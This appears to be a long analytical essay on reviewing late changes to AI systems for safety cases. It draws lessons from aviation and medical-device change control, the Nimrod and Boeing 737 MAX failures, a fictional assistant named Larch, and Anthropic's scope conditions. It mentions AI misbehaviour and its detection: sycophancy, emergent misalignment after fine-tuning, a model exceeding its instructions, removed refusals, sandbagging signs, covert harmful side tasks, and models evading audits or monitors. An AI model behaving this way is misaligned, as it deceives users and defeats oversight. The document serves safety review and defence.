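The ban on changes covers a short interval before the official test rather than the whole period until the aircraft enters service. The FAA can also authorize exceptions. For example, it might accept a test aircraft with temporary seats if the test concerned the landing gear. If engineers find a fault during testing, they can redesign the part, but they have to show conformity again before presenting the changed aircraft for another official test.

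Section 21.35 also requires the applicant, before the official flight tests, to show that the aircraft meets the structural requirements and conforms to the design, complete the necessary ground tests, and give the FAA a report of its own flight tests. Many types of aircraft must then fly at least 150 hours to show that they are reliable, or 300 hours if they have a type of turbine engine that no certified aircraft has used before. If practicable, the applicant should make these flights on the same aircraft it used to show compliance.

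#### Changes to an approved design

Once the FAA has certified a design, the manufacturer must class each change as minor or major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects whether the aircraft is safe to fly. Every other change is major. The manufacturer can get a minor change approved under a method the FAA has accepted, without first submitting the supporting data. For a major change, it must submit the data and show that the changed design meets the applicable requirements. If a change requires investigating nearly the whole design again, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate.

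Whether an aircraft change counts as minor or major depends on its effects, not on how much work it takes. A new cabin layout may take months and still be minor, while a small change to the flight controls can be major. The weakness of this approach is its circularity, because someone has to judge the effects before deciding how thoroughly to investigate them. Nuclear licensees partly avoid this by asking what would happen if their judgment were wrong.

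#### Tracing a change through software

For aircraft software, engineers use change impact analysis, which means tracing a change to everything it could affect. They can do this because, under DO-178C, the main industry standard, they link each system requirement to more detailed requirements, then to the code that implements them and the tests that check the code. When someone changes a line of code, the engineers can follow these links in both directions.

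Imagine that an engineer alters one number in the code that smooths airspeed readings for an autopilot. The analysis might go like this:

1. The requirement links identify three autopilot requirements that depend on the smoothed reading, and 40 tests of those requirements.
2. A search for other code that uses the reading shows that the stall warning depends on it too.
3. Checks of timing and memory show that the new code runs as fast as the old and needs no more space.
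4. The engineers confirm that the software for cabin lighting runs in a separate partition, which the autopilot code cannot affect.
5. They repeat the autopilot and stall-warning tests, but not the lighting tests.

The set of links must be complete and the partition must be effective. If nobody had recorded that the stall warning used the reading, the engineers might have skipped the most important tests.

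DO-178C also grades software by the worst effect its failure could have. Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, must meet 71 objectives, and someone other than the author must check 30 of them. Level D software, whose failure would have a minor effect, must meet 26 objectives, two of which need an independent check. A one-line change to Level A software therefore receives more scrutiny than a long rewrite of Level D software. Software that can have no effect on safety is exempt from these requirements.

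### Medical devices: approving future changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device in advance, under a procedure designed partly for devices that use machine learning. Ordinarily, a manufacturer needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is a burden for a manufacturer that wants to retrain its software whenever it has more data. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. The manufacturer can then make any change that stays within the plan without a new submission.

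The FDA finalized its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. It recommends three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications, specific enough for someone to verify each of them;
- a modification protocol, which explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release the update;
- an impact assessment, which covers the benefits and risks of each modification, how the modifications affect one another, and their combined effect.

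The manufacturer of a hypothetical device that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays might plan to retrain it on more images to reduce false alarms, and later to support another make of X-ray machine. The protocol would specify which images to use, require the test images to be kept separate from the training images, and set the accuracy each new version must reach. The manufacturer would not release a version that missed the target. It also could not use the plan to add lung cancer detection, because that would be a new use of the device.

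The FDA therefore reviews the rules for a change before the manufacturer makes it. The manufacturer later applies those rules and keeps records that the FDA can inspect. To loosen the accuracy target or alter the plan in another important way, the manufacturer generally has to ask the FDA to review the plan again. If it departs from the plan, it loses its exemption from filing a new submission.

#### How much testing an update needs

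The X-ray manufacturer may need to show that a retrained version detects collapsed lungs about as well as the old one. It can run both versions on the same images from patients who have the condition. If the plan allows sensitivity (the share of cases detected) to fall by at most m, and the versions disagree on a proportion D of the images, the approximate number of images needed is:

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.84)² × D ÷ m²

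This gives the new version an 80% chance of passing if the two versions are equally sensitive, and at most about a 5% chance if it is less sensitive by the full amount m. If the plan allows a fall of three percentage points, the manufacturer needs about 340 images when the versions disagree on 5% of them, and about 1,030 when they disagree on 15%.

An update that changes more of the device's answers takes more evidence to justify, even if the average accuracy looks the same. The manufacturer has to know what the device is for, because it needs representative images and a correct answer for each one, but it does not have to know which of the network's weights changed or why.

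### How far the comparison with AI holds

Change impact analysis works in aircraft because engineers can usually list what depends on a component. They cannot make such a list for an AI model, because the same weights contribute to answers on many subjects and further training can adjust all of them. When researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, its answers to unrelated questions changed too. A reviewer who treated the fine-tuning as a change to coding alone, and repeated only the coding tests, would have missed the changes in those other answers, which were the most worrying result.

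When there isn't time to retest everything, the chance of finding damage from a late change depends heavily on tracing. Suppose a safety case relies on 100 behaviours, a late change damages one of them, and reviewers have time to retest ten. If tracing has a 95% chance of including the damaged behaviour in those ten, and the test reliably detects the damage, the reviewers have a 95% chance of finding it. If all 100 behaviours are equally likely to be the damaged one, their chance is 10%. They could improve it by running many quicker tests, but they could no longer use the nature of the change to justify skipping the other 90.

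Engineers outside AI also overlook connections between the parts of a system, and their procedures did not prevent the failed reviews of the Nimrod aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX. Some parts of an AI system are also easier to separate than others. If a developer replaces only the filter that screens finished answers, the model's unfiltered answers stay the same, so earlier tests of the model without filters remain valid, although earlier tests of the whole system do not. A new system prompt is harder to isolate because it is part of the model's input for every answer.

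Medical devices are the most useful comparison because retraining can change a medical network in unexpected ways too. The FDA's approach depends on testing the whole function again, not on showing that the change is local. Such testing is feasible when a device has one narrow job and doctors can say what the right answers are. It is harder for a general-purpose model, because people use it for thousands of purposes and many of its failures are not simply wrong answers.

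OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o shows how a plan approved in advance could fail. If a regulator had approved a plan based on the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release, the update would probably have passed, since none of them measured sycophancy. A plan can still be useful for a narrower part of the system, such as a filter with a defined list of forbidden requests, but someone has to keep the test attacks up to date as people invent new ones.

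Like the first part of an FDA plan, the limits on later improvements in Buhl and colleagues' example safety case define which changes the developer may make. An FDA plan also specifies the tests the developer must run after each permitted change and the results it needs. Such tests could reveal a change in behaviour even when the developer stays within a limit on computing.

| Practice | What it depends on | How well it carries over to AI |
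|---|---|---|
| Recording the version reviewed | A complete list of the system's parts | Well, if the record includes prompts, filters and other settings as well as weights |
| Banning changes before an official test | The developer's ability to hold one version still | Well, but each later version needs its own check |
| Grading changes by potential hazard | Knowing what the system could do at worst | Well, though a short round of training may rank high |
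| Renewed sign-off | Someone with the authority to refuse | Well, but it has to rely more on new tests and less on analysis |
| Periodic review of accumulated changes | Enough time to carry it out | Well, at much shorter intervals |
| Approving future changes in advance | A narrow use and tests that cover it | Partly: better for filters than for the model itself |
| Retesting only what a change affects | A reliable map of connections | Poorly for further training; better for separate components |

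Grading changes is still useful when nobody can trace their effects, but the choice of criterion matters more. The number of training examples and the amount of computing are easy to measure but are poor guides to the effect on behaviour. The FAA's definition of a minor change requires a judgment that the effects are negligible, and the developer does not yet know whether that is true of further training. ONR's criterion fits AI better because it grades a change by the harm it could do if it were faulty. If a faulty round of training could remove a model's refusals to help with biological weapons, it belongs in a high class even if the developer used ten examples and expects no such effect.

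Developers could reasonably object that this would put almost every round of post-training in the highest class. A nuclear plant may operate for decades, but AI companies replace their models within months and update filters even more often. If each update required a full review, companies would either stop making useful repairs or find reasons to put them in a lower class. Delaying an update can also be dangerous when it fixes a known jailbreak. These are good reasons to make the review of small changes fast, with tests and reviewers ready in advance, but they are not evidence that the changes are safe.

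Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the pace of review to the pace of change. Auditors would periodically examine what changes slowly, such as a company's governance and safety culture. A new release or serious incident would trigger another review, and automated monitoring would check for changes in the system's settings and behaviour. This resembles the nuclear industry's use of periodic reviews alongside controls on individual modifications. Monitoring is more important for AI than for nuclear plants because an AI system's settings can change between reviews without any visible work on the system. However, monitoring can miss harmful behaviour that it wasn't set up to detect.

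The British practice of settling different questions at different stages may also be useful, especially for decisions that are hard to reverse. A developer that hosts its model on its own servers can withdraw an update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but if it publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded. A late change to weights that will be published therefore deserves more scrutiny before release than the same change to a hosted model.

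## Two failed reviews: the Nimrod aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

Rules for controlling changes work only if people apply them and they cover the change that matters. In two aviation programmes, the reviews failed and people died. An independent adviser endorsed an unfinished safety case for the British Nimrod. Boeing made a flight-control function on the 737 MAX more powerful late in development, and people whose conclusions depended on the function's design did not learn enough about the change.

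### The Nimrod's open hazards

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, serial number XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, and XV230 had been in service since 1969. The British government appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) nearly two years later.

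Fuel most likely overflowed while XV230 was refuelling in the air, then ignited on a duct carrying hot air from the engines. Haddon-Cave said in a 2013 speech, *Piper 25 Oil & Gas UK Conference*, that the pipes were at 400 degrees. In *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the crew could not reach the fire and that this part of the fuselage had no automatic fire suppression.

The danger had built up over two decades. Hawker Siddeley fitted the hot-air duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added an air-conditioning pack with its own hot duct in about 1979 and made air-to-air refuelling a permanent feature in about 1989. An engineer who looked only at the refuelling equipment could easily have missed the danger, because it depended on where the older ducts ran.

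The Nimrod safety case was a chance to examine these modifications together. Work on it ran from 2001 to 2005, and regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, which managed the aircraft, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

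BAE Systems listed the fire hazard from the hot duct as H73 but did not assess it properly. It left 40% of all the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These groups overlap, since H73 had both labels. For many of these hazards, BAE Systems offered only a vague recommendation for further work.

Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, the summary of his review. He concluded that competent work would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. Such judgements are easier to make after an accident, but this one is more convincing than most because the hazard was already on the list.

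### What the independent adviser did

QinetiQ had not read any of BAE Systems' reports when it signed off the work. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave QinetiQ and the project team the misleading impression that the task was complete and ready to sign off. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems deliberately withheld the number of hazards it had left open or unclassified. QinetiQ sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical meeting, failed to ask any intelligent questions and later endorsed the work, contrary to the relevant regulations and standards.

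BAE Systems' silence explains part of the failure, but QinetiQ could have discovered the problem by reading a small part of the reports. If 40% of the hazards on a long list are open, a random sample of five will include no open hazards about 8% of the time (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078). For a sample of ten, this falls to about 0.6%. Finding even one open hazard should have prompted QinetiQ to ask how many others there were.

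A reader would also have had to judge whether BAE Systems had classified the remaining risks correctly and whether it had supplied evidence that its proposed precautions worked. QinetiQ did not check this either.

QinetiQ never clarified its role, and the project team never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case. The Independent quoted Haddon-Cave's criticism that QinetiQ had failed to act as the ministry's independent "conscience", and noted that the company had once been part of the ministry. Those ties may have mattered, but a company without them would have been just as ineffective if it had endorsed reports it hadn't read.

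After the sign-off, the project team assessed the outstanding risks itself. It classified H73 as "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave considered plainly wrong. The hazard would therefore have looked dealt with to someone who later consulted the safety case.

In November 2004, while the work was still under way, a hot-air duct of the same kind ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave wrote that this should have been a "wake up call". This new evidence was reason enough to look at H73 again, even though the aircraft's design had not changed.

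### Schedule, savings and deference

BAE Systems rushed the work and cut corners. The project team had a relatively junior person manage the task without adequate supervision and did not follow its own safety management plan. The team worked in a ministry preoccupied with reorganization and savings. The Defence Logistics Organisation, which supported military equipment in service, was under pressure to cut its output costs by 20% in five years. A 1998 report on the Nimrod had already warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands on an old aircraft.

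Many of those involved also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. On that assumption, the safety case was just paperwork, and there was little reason to read it closely or delay it. The assumption also made it easier for each organization to defer to another. QinetiQ accepted BAE Systems' account of its own work, and the project team signed off the work without checking it. Three organizations appeared to agree that the task was complete, but only BAE Systems knew in detail what remained to be done.

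Haddon-Cave did not treat these pressures as an excuse. Besides the organizations, he significantly criticized three managers at BAE Systems, three members of the project team, two people at QinetiQ and two senior figures who had run the Defence Logistics Organisation.

### How MCAS became more powerful

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, also a 737 MAX, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board.

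The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected how it handled. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS did this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for high-speed "windup turns", in which the pilot steadily tightens the turn. It later changed the software to counter the nose's tendency to rise at low speeds and high angles of attack. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes this as a shift from a "relatively benign" system to "a much more aggressive" one.

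Press reports in 2019 said that the safety analysis Boeing gave the FAA described a limit of 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement per command, while the aircraft in service allowed 2.5 degrees. Anyone relying on the older figure would have assessed less than a quarter of the movement the aircraft allowed.

A limit on each command also does not limit the total if the software can repeat the command. In its later review of the aircraft, the FAA (2021) listed reliance on a single angle-of-attack sensor as its first safety issue and repeated commands after an MCAS reset as its second. According to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*, investigators suspected that on both flights one faulty sensor had wrongly indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling (losing lift). MCAS then pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

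The change therefore required engineers to reconsider how far the stabilizer could move, how often MCAS might activate in ordinary flying, what a false sensor reading could do, and whether pilots could recover in time. Anyone who had accepted the earlier design because MCAS moved the stabilizer only slightly, and only in unusual manoeuvres, could not assume the same reasoning still applied.

### Who did not learn enough about the change

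The FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review after the second accident. Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board, led 28 specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. None of the FAA's representatives had worked on certifying the 737 MAX. The team met for four weeks in total and spent two of them examining certification records held by Boeing.

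According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel found that the FAA could not have properly assessed Boeing's proposals for certifying MCAS because it knew too little about the function and had limited involvement in overseeing it. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reported that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about the system.

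Reuters quoted the team's finding that the certification documents sent to the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete, integrated function. Even a diligent reader of these documents would have found it hard to see the whole system. Specialists could each examine their own part without anyone asking how the sensor, software, stabilizer and pilots would work together.

Boeing employees did some of the FAA's certification work under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization, which lets a manufacturer's staff act on the agency's behalf. Such staff know the aircraft well, but AIN reported that the team found signs of "undue pressures" on them during the 737 MAX programme. The team also recommended examining whether the scheme's bureaucracy was hindering necessary communication.

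The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also investigated. Over 18 months, its investigators received an estimated 600,000 pages of records and held about two dozen official interviews. Democratic members' staff wrote the resulting report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), in much harsher language than the technical team used. They accuse Boeing's management of a lack of transparency and the FAA of "grossly insufficient oversight".

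The committee's staff concluded that the chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it and that pilots were uninformed about it. They also criticized Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond. These faults made each other worse, because pilots who don't know a function exists will probably take longer to recognize that it has gone wrong.

JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure among the committee's five main themes. Boeing was competing with the Airbus A320neo and wanted to control costs and keep to its production schedule. This pressure helps explain why a late redesign was unwelcome, but it does not by itself explain why particular people did not receive particular information.

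After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had another chance to reconsider the assumptions about pilots. Nine days after the crash, it ordered changes to the flight manual to give crews a procedure for regaining control of the stabilizer, but the aircraft stayed in service. The second crash came about four months later, and the FAA grounded the 737 MAX in the United States three days after that.

### Which controls would have caught the failures

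For the Nimrod, it would probably have been enough to require that nobody sign off the work until they had read the reports and someone had dealt with every open hazard. The essential parts of this control already existed on paper. The regulations called for a safety case, the project team had a safety management plan, and an independent adviser was supposed to check the work. The people responsible did not do what these required.

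Requiring reviewers to list the documents they have read and the hazards still open, next to their signature, is therefore more useful than another general instruction to be careful, which would have added little. QinetiQ would have had no BAE Systems reports to list. A dishonest reviewer could still make false entries, but a careless one would have to notice what they had skipped, and the decision-maker could see it too.

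The 737 MAX review lacked a reliable way to trace the change in MCAS to every safety assessment that depended on the old design and to inform the people who had reviewed those assessments. The US Changed Product Rule provided only part of this. It requires a manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft to show that the changed areas, and any areas they affect, meet the applicable requirements. The manufacturer doesn't have to reassess unaffected areas, and some parts can continue to meet older versions of the regulations. The first 737 was certified in 1967, and some of the requirements for the MAX dated from then.

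The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process and that it worked for separate, self-contained changes. But the process did not adequately address cumulative effects, the integration of systems or human factors, and it did not require anyone to analyse all the interactions across the aircraft. The FAA and Boeing had also not fully applied some available rules and methods that would have helped with integration and human factors. Members of the team recommended evaluating every change from the perspective of the whole aircraft, including its flight and maintenance crews.

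The Changed Product Rule also uses the wrong baseline for detecting changes made during development, because it compares the new aircraft with an already approved design, in this case the older 737. Both the mild and the aggressive forms of MCAS were new relative to that design, so the comparison alone would not reveal that MCAS had grown stronger since its last assessment. Detecting that requires a record of successive versions. The rule that a test aircraft must match its drawings would not help either, because the aircraft can match the latest drawings while a safety assessment still describes an earlier design.

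| | Nimrod | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| How the review failed | **The adviser endorsed unfinished work** | **News of a change did not reach people whose conclusions depended on it** |
| Control that would probably have caught it | No sign-off with reports unread or hazards open | Tracing the change to every affected assessment and informing its reviewers |
| Was it on paper? | Yes, in its essentials, but people did not follow it | Partly, but the rules did not require analysis of all interactions |
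| Most useful improvement | Show what the reviewer read and what remains open | Link each conclusion to the design limits it relies on |

Validity conditions would help most with failures like that of the 737 MAX. If a reviewer states that a conclusion holds only while a single command moves the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees, an engineer who raises that limit can see that the conclusion no longer holds.

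Such a condition would not have prevented what happened on the Nimrod, because H73 was already labelled open. The people signing off the work needed to read the label and refuse to continue. A review process for AI therefore has to guard against both unrecorded changes and reviewers who ignore recorded problems.

### The long record of safer use

Defenders of safety cases and delegated certification can reply that people have used both for decades without such failures becoming routine. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, from the Military Aviation Authority, which now regulates British military aircraft, traces Britain's use of safety cases in nuclear licensing back to 1965. Offshore oil operators have needed them since 1992, when regulations were introduced after the Piper Alpha platform disaster, which killed 167 people. The Authority still requires safety cases and describes them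 as good practice.

Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases. He recommended that the military bring them in-house, rename them "Risk Cases" and make them more focused, proportionate and relevant. He evidently thought that a better safety case could have saved XV230.

In October 2019, Hart wrote that civil aviation had averaged one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide over five years, and that only one airline passenger had died in the United States in more than ten years. He credited the FAA's certification process with a major part in this record. His team called for better communication within the delegation scheme but took no position on whether delegation was desirable.

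This is strong evidence that modern air travel is safe, but weaker evidence about delegated certification, because pilots, maintenance and air traffic control also keep accidents rare. A long record can also hide poor reviews. The Nimrod flew for about 17 years after the last of its three crucial design flaws was introduced, and its apparently good record persuaded people that it was "safe anyway". Millions of airline flights are far better evidence than the history of one small military fleet, but they don't show whether a particular review would catch a late change.

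The wide use of safety cases shows mainly that regulators and companies find them worthwhile. The Military Aviation Authority acknowledges that military safety cases have too often just collected evidence, without a coherent argument connecting it to the claim that the aircraft is safe. The weaknesses were therefore not confined to the Nimrod, although disaster inquiries never examine most safety cases.

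The Nimrod and 737 MAX cases cannot show how often reviews fail, since investigators examined them closely only because people had died. Estimating a failure rate would require a representative sample of reviews, including those in which a reviewer approved unfinished work and no accident followed. The same problem makes it hard to identify warning signs. Suppose 90% of programmes with failed reviews were under schedule pressure, but so were 80% of programmes with sound ones. Learning that a programme is under pressure would then multiply the odds of a failed review by only about 1.1 (0.9 ÷ 0.8).

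The two cases show that appointing an independent adviser does not guarantee a review, and that an aircraft can comply with certification rules and still be unsafe. The Nimrod case is stronger evidence about what would have prevented the accident. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230, while Hart only asked whether poor communication was partly responsible for the failure to address the consequences of changing MCAS. The House committee's staff wrote that the 737 MAX crashes did not have a single cause. Better notice of the change might have led someone to object, but that person would still have needed the authority to make Boeing redesign a system that relied on one sensor.

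## Reviewing what changed after the main review

When Boeing made MCAS more powerful, the people who had assessed the milder version needed to learn of the change and reconsider their conclusions. For an AI safety case, a compensatory review serves this purpose. It follows the main review and examines whatever has changed since the reference version. This saves time because the reviewer can keep any earlier work that the changes left valid, but the reviewer has to be able to identify that work.

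Developers have no settled method for this. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues listed when and how to update a safety case after deployment among the questions that still needed research. A workable procedure, assembled from nuclear and aviation practice, has six steps:

1. Obtain a complete list of differences between the reference version and the version the developer now wants to release.
2. Trace each difference to the claims and evidence it could affect.
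3. Grade each difference by the harm it could do if it were faulty.
4. Repeat the affected tests on the new version, and add tests for anything the old ones could not measure.
5. Revise the conclusion, which may mean keeping it, narrowing it or withdrawing it.
6. Sign for the new version, which becomes the reference version for later changes.

### Where the steps can fail

An incomplete list of changes is the worst failure, because nobody traces, grades or tests a change they don't know about. Even if staff forget to record only one change in 20, and the omissions are independent, the list for a system with 20 changes has only a 36% chance of being complete (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The reviewer should therefore compare the stored records of both versions item by item rather than rely on what staff remember.

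Some of the records needed to list these changes already exist. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said that people review code before it enters the company's shared codebases. A Claude model also checks proposed changes for mismatches between their stated purpose and their actual effects. However, research code reaches the main codebase less consistently, so a list based on these records could miss some of it. The list would also miss changes outside the code, such as a smaller monitoring team or a new group of customers.

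The list should also include new evidence, such as a jailbreak discovered since the main review. It should start from the date when the authors stopped adding evidence, which may be well before the date on the document, as it was in Anthropic's pilot report.

Tracing changes is little help after further training, so the reviewer should reopen every claim about what the model can do or tends to do and use new tests to determine which still hold. The reviewer should also trace changes in combination, because two changes that are harmless separately can be dangerous together.

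If only large changes need review, many small ones can add up without anyone looking at them. Suppose a safety case allows up to 1% of harmful requests to succeed, and the rate for the reference version is 0.4%. The developer must ask for a review of any update that raises the rate by more than 0.3 percentage points. Four updates each raise it by 0.2 points. None needs a review, but together they bring the rate to 1.2%, which is over the limit.

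Comparing each update with the reference version, instead of with the previous update, would trigger a review at the second update. But the developer may not notice the increase, because reliably detecting a rise from 0.4% to 0.6% takes nearly 20,000 trials of each version. A limit on the number of updates, or on the time between full reviews, doesn't depend on such measurements.

The later steps can fail in less obvious ways. Repeating the old tests won't catch a fault they never measured, as happened with OpenAI's sycophantic update. Reviewers may also treat their earlier conclusion as the default and look only for reasons to abandon it. They can guard against this by asking whether they would approve the new version if they had never seen the old one.

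The system may also change again before the reviewer signs. If changes arrive at random about once a week, a five-day compensatory review has a 49% chance of finishing before the next one (e^(−5/7) ≈ 0.49). The developer has to either freeze the version until the reviewer signs or accept another round of review.

### A fictional example: four claims and four late changes

Larch is a fictional AI assistant for business customers. An independent reviewer has accepted its safety case for checkpoint 14, with filter version 7 and system prompt version 3. The top claim, that Larch is safe enough for these customers, depends on four others:

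- **Capability:** Larch cannot carry out a serious cyberattack without expert help. It solved none of 20 hard test tasks.
- **Disposition:** Larch rarely goes beyond its instructions. It did so in 2 of 1,000 test runs.
- **Safeguards:** Larch's refusals and a misuse filter together stop at least 99% of requests for help with weapons.
- **Monitoring:** Within a day, staff read every conversation that an automated monitor flags. They can read 500 a day, and the monitor flags about 300.

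The developer then makes four late changes. It gives Larch another week of reinforcement learning and loosens the filter, which has been blocking harmless questions from chemical companies. It also adds a tool that lets Larch run code with internet access, and edits the system prompt to tell Larch to finish tasks without asking for confirmation.

| Change | Claims it reopens | Why | What the reviewer must see |
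|---|---|---|---|
| Another week of reinforcement learning | All four | Training can alter abilities, tendencies and refusals; the developer tuned the monitor on the old model's answers | All capability, disposition and safeguard tests on the new checkpoint; proof that the monitor still flags planted misuse |
| Looser misuse filter | Safeguards, monitoring | More misuse reaches the model, so the monitor may flag more conversations | New attacks on the filter, including borderline requests; expected number of flags against what staff can read |
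| Code tool | All four | Larch can act on other computers, and the filter reads only the conversation | Capability tests with the tool; Larch's behaviour when it has more access than it needs; attacks hidden in files; logs of tool use |
| Edited system prompt | Disposition, safeguards | Larch acts where it used to ask, and may refuse less | Disposition and refusal tests under the new prompt |

The system prompt is not a reason to reopen the capability claim, because in the original capability tests Larch was already told to keep going without asking. A reviewer should write down a reason like this for every claim they leave closed, so that others can challenge the reason.

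The developer had classed the filter and prompt edits as minor because each took an afternoon, but the reviewer moves both to the highest class. A faulty filter could let through requests for help with weapons. The new prompt is riskier in combination with the tool, which lets Larch run commands instead of only writing answers. Larch would no longer ask the customer before running a risky command, so it could damage another company's computers a day before staff read the conversation.

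Four changes that can each be on or off make 16 possible versions. The reviewer needs thorough tests of only the one the developer intends to release, which has all four. These are the results:

- Larch solves 3 of the 20 hard tasks, so the capability claim fails.
- It goes beyond its instructions in 11 of 1,000 runs, compared with 2 before.
- The refusals and the looser filter stop all 300 attempted attacks.
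- A small trial suggests that the monitor will flag 640 conversations a day, leaving 140 unread.

The developer withdraws the tool and restores filter version 7. The reviewer can't assume that this solves the problem, because the extra training may have caused some of the new successes, so testers repeat the capability and disposition tests on the reduced version. Larch solves none of the 20 tasks and goes beyond its instructions in 3 of 1,000 runs. Another trial suggests about 310 flags a day. Testers don't need to repeat the 300 attacks, because filter version 7 blocks everything the looser one blocked and more.

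The reviewer signs off on checkpoint 15 with filter version 7, system prompt version 4 and no code tool. If the developer's list had left out the system prompt, testers might have run every disposition test with prompt version 3, and the reviewer would have signed off on a combination that nobody planned to release.

### A stated scope of applicability

Developers would prefer not to repeat this work for every update. They can instead state in the safety case which later models it covers, as Section 7 of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report does. That section lists the claims that a later model or event could invalidate and gives examples of circumstances that would cast doubt on each claim unless further investigation resolved the issue.

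| What the report relies on | Circumstances that would call it into doubt |
|---|---|
| An alignment audit and capability assessment of every widely used model | Broad use, even inside Anthropic, of a newly fine-tuned model |
| No known dangerous, consistent goals beyond those already discussed | An updated audit with major new findings |
| Audit methods that can find dangerous goals | A deliberately misaligned model evades all of them; new capability results cast doubt on them; or an audited model attempts something unexpected and egregious |
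| Capability tests that can detect abilities that would undermine the audit | A new method cuts the failure rate on any sabotage test to less than half that of Opus 4.6, probably through real ability |
| No new abilities that undermine the audit | Reasoning gains worth at least three months of early-2025 frontier progress over Opus 4.6; or a competitive model that does far more of its reasoning outside readable text |
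| Capabilities that are not suspiciously low | Scores on risky tasks peak early in fine-tuning and then slowly fall, without a clear innocent explanation |
| Many ways to see what the model does | Use in a relevant setting where fewer than 25 technical staff have meaningful visibility |
| Safeguards outside the model that still work | A dramatic gain in subtle harmful action, such as a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task unnoticed |
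| Human involvement in critical safety and security research | Models do nearly all the important work in one such area, and no expert regularly reviews it in enough depth |
| Security that makes hidden backdoors and theft of weights difficult | A model that is not substantially more capable manages either, or Anthropic finds further weaknesses |
| No major government relies heavily on Claude for high-stakes decisions | Credible evidence that any language-model system has such a role in a major government where Claude is deployed |
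| Gradual progress | At least five times as many reinforcement-learning episodes, or pretraining gains worth five times the computing, compared with the previous significantly deployed model that the report covers |

Anthropic expects the first condition to affect nearly all new models. Repeating part of the audit can bring a model back within scope if the findings are similar to, or less concerning than, those for Opus 4.6. For a model fine-tuned from the same base with similar methods and at a similar scale, the repeat might consist of the automated audit, a review of training data and SHADE-Arena.

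A very small "patch" needs no repeat evaluation if it uses less than 5% of the computing used to fine-tune a model that Anthropic has already evaluated, and if Anthropic has good reason to expect no substantial change in the relevant behaviour. The second requirement matters more than the computing limit, because researchers have removed most of a model's refusals with just ten training examples. Read strictly, the exception doesn't cover a second patch on top of the first, because nobody has evaluated the patched model.

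The limit on progress is weaker because it compares each model with the previous one. Three successive models could each use four times as many reinforcement-learning episodes as the one before without reaching the fivefold limit, and the third would use 64 times as many as Opus 4.6. Such a model would probably fail the condition on reasoning, because that condition always compares a new model with Opus 4.6.

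METR's only disagreement with Section 7 was that it lacks a condition METR had asked for, that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. Such use was a real possibility, since Anthropic expected major technology companies, including some other frontier developers, to make substantial use of Opus 4.6.

METR also thought the changes in scale and training between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 might be too large for the older model's good behaviour to provide strong assurance about the newer one. METR treated this as a minor issue, but the doubt grows if a developer repeats the inference across several successive models.

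The circumstances in Section 7 are examples, so a reviewer should look for others. For instance, they do not include a cut in automated monitoring, which would reduce how much of the model's behaviour Anthropic could see. Variants of a covered model can also need their own assessment. For example, Anthropic included a separate alignment assessment of a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals in a broader risk report.

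### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the European Union's Code of Practice

The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes a more formal way to reuse an assessment. The chapter is for providers of the most advanced models. In a statement on the website *AI Act Documents*, the chairs who led the drafting describe the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act.

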